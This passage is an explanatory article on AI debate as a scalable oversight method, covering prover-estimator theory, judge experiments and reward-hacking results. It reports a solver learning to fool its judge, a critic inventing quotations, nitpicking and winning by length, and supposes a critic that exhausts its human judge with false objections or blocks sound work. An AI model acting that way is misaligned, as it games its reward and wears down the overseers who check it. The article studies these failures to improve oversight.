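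The fixed number of judgements can still be very large. It grows with the square of K, which limits how far the final answer can shift when people's answers to individual questions become slightly more or less likely. With the constants printed in the paper, a single disputed step would need about 20 million human answers even if K is only 1. Proofs like this rarely aim for small constants, so far fewer answers would probably be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

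The bigger limitation is the length of the written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version people could check is too long to produce. In the code review, the defender would have to document in advance how and why every part of the program works.

### Putting a number on doubt

The 2025 proposal, prover-estimator debate, keeps the repeated splitting but changes what each side does. The defender, or prover, splits a claim into parts. The critic, or estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The defender then chooses a part and says whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. The defender's reward depends on how wrong the estimate is, which a human judgement settles in the last round.

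This lets the critic respond well to an obfuscated argument. If one of ten claims is false and nobody knows which, the critic can give each a 90% chance of being true. The defender will probably choose a true claim, and the critic's estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If the defender hides the flaw again in the next two rounds, the error falls to one point and then to a tenth of a point, so the defender gains almost nothing. A critic who dishonestly gives low probabilities to clearly true claims makes much larger errors, which an honest defender can exploit.

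Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest defender can win against any critic if the defender knows the answer to every part of its argument and the argument is stable. In a stable argument, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its parts to be right, ρ is 10.

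They also prove that an honest critic can win on average against a dishonest defender, even one whose argument is unstable, with a comparable amount of computing. But the bound on the critic's computing grows quickly with the number of parts into which the defender splits each claim. It includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of parts, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. Halving claims therefore takes the critic much less computing, though it takes ten rounds instead of three to get from 1,000 steps to one.

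The rules also reject some correct arguments. If a true conclusion depends on many delicate steps and the defender can't find a more robust argument for it, the critic wins without finding a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because such arguments can't be distinguished from false ones under these rules. In July 2026, they corrected an error in their main theorem's definition of stability.

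The three people who found the error also worked on *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), which sets out newer rules. Under these rules, the critic either shows that an argument is too fragile or picks one claim to pursue. Suppose a defender says that two-thirds of 99 published papers support a conclusion. If most of the 99 don't really support it, at least a quarter of the papers the defender relies on must be bad, so a critic who picks one of those at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a bad one. If the defender says that only 50 of the 99 support the conclusion, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, and the defender loses for relying on so narrow a margin.

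With three levels like the first example, the bottom level would have about 970,000 claims. A random search reaches a flaw at least one time in 64, so about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of finding one. Unlike the 2025 result, the guarantee holds for each question rather than on average.

Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do much better if they treat human judgement as a black box, with access to people's answers but not to how they reach them. The number of judgements needed to find a flaw grows as ρ to the power of the number of levels. For the 1,000-step argument, in which every step is essential, that is 10³, or 1,000, so the judge could finish in six minutes only because the critic already knew where to look.

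*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for similar guarantees with a single AI and no opponent, so there would be no critic to raise false objections.

### Experiments with people and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, in three turns of at most 100 words each. In the comparison condition, a single AI argued for one answer, which could be wrong.

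| Judges | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One-sided argument | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate, then a weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The gain for people is encouraging, but they are still wrong about four times in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing. Part of the gain may not reflect learning. The debate group started well below 50% accuracy, and a debate that only made people doubt their wrong beliefs would have moved them towards 50%.

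AI judges also benefit unevenly from debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic could agree or disagree with a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate improved verdicts in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. In the other two pairs, it made no clear difference, and the judges did less checking themselves. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one of these judges verified the solution in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, when it otherwise mostly summarised what the critic had said.

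Where debate helped, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Later replies changed at most 6% of verdicts, so a single critique may be enough when a judge needs only a verdict.

The best evidence on over-reporting comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). They trained a Google model to solve mathematical problems and criticise its own solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. Training with a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the model was rewarded using the true answers. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and accuracy fell later in training. Training with a critic largely prevented this.

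The critic, however, received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it did often early in training but rarely by the end. It had learned to point out real gaps and to nitpick the wording of problems, though nitpicking seldom won a majority of the judge's votes. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the judge focus more on the mathematics again.

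In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, a critic will usually learn to exploit its judge. They also describe a similar experiment by another team in which the critic learned to win with spurious critiques.

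These three experiments show how critics influence judges. None of them used the branching rule, in which the judge checks only the last step, so they can't show whether the large theoretical reduction in checking would appear in practice.

### Could a critic wear down its judge?

A critic trained to win has reason to avoid objections that will fail, at least if it is penalized for them, but one trying to exhaust its judge might raise them anyway. The one-objection rule would still limit the judge's work to one check per debate, but it doesn't limit the number of debates.

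Suppose 1,000 pieces of work arrive and 20 are flawed. If each check takes six minutes, a critic that objects only to the flawed ones takes up two hours of the judge's time. A critic that objects to all of them takes up 100 hours, 98 of them spent checking work that has no flaws. A small penalty for each objection would deter a critic that cares about its score, but not one with other aims. For that critic, someone would have to limit the number of objections directly.

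Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the judge's decisions, so that people judge only some of the debates. That may be good enough for training, but a software maintainer needs a reliable answer about each reported flaw. The 2023 proposal uses no human judges after training. Users trust the defender's answer unless the critic objects, so a critic that always objected could block sound work until a person stepped in.

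The critic could also do more harm if the last step were hard to judge. Looking up a library's version takes a minute, but deciding whether a real flaw matters can take much longer, as with the payroll program. A critic can win by pointing out a typo if the judge checks only whether a step contains an error. Having the judge also decide whether the error affects the conclusion may require much of the work that the debate was supposed to avoid.

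The proofs also assume that a human judge answers the thousandth question as reliably as the first. Unless this assumption fails, the critic can make the judge's verdicts take more work but can't make them less accurate. A real judge who had found 98% of disputed steps to be correct, and had other work waiting, might begin to approve them without looking, as people did with unreliable alarms. The judge would then reject the critic's true objections along with its false ones. A limit on checks per debate does not prevent this, so the judge also needs a limit on checks per day.
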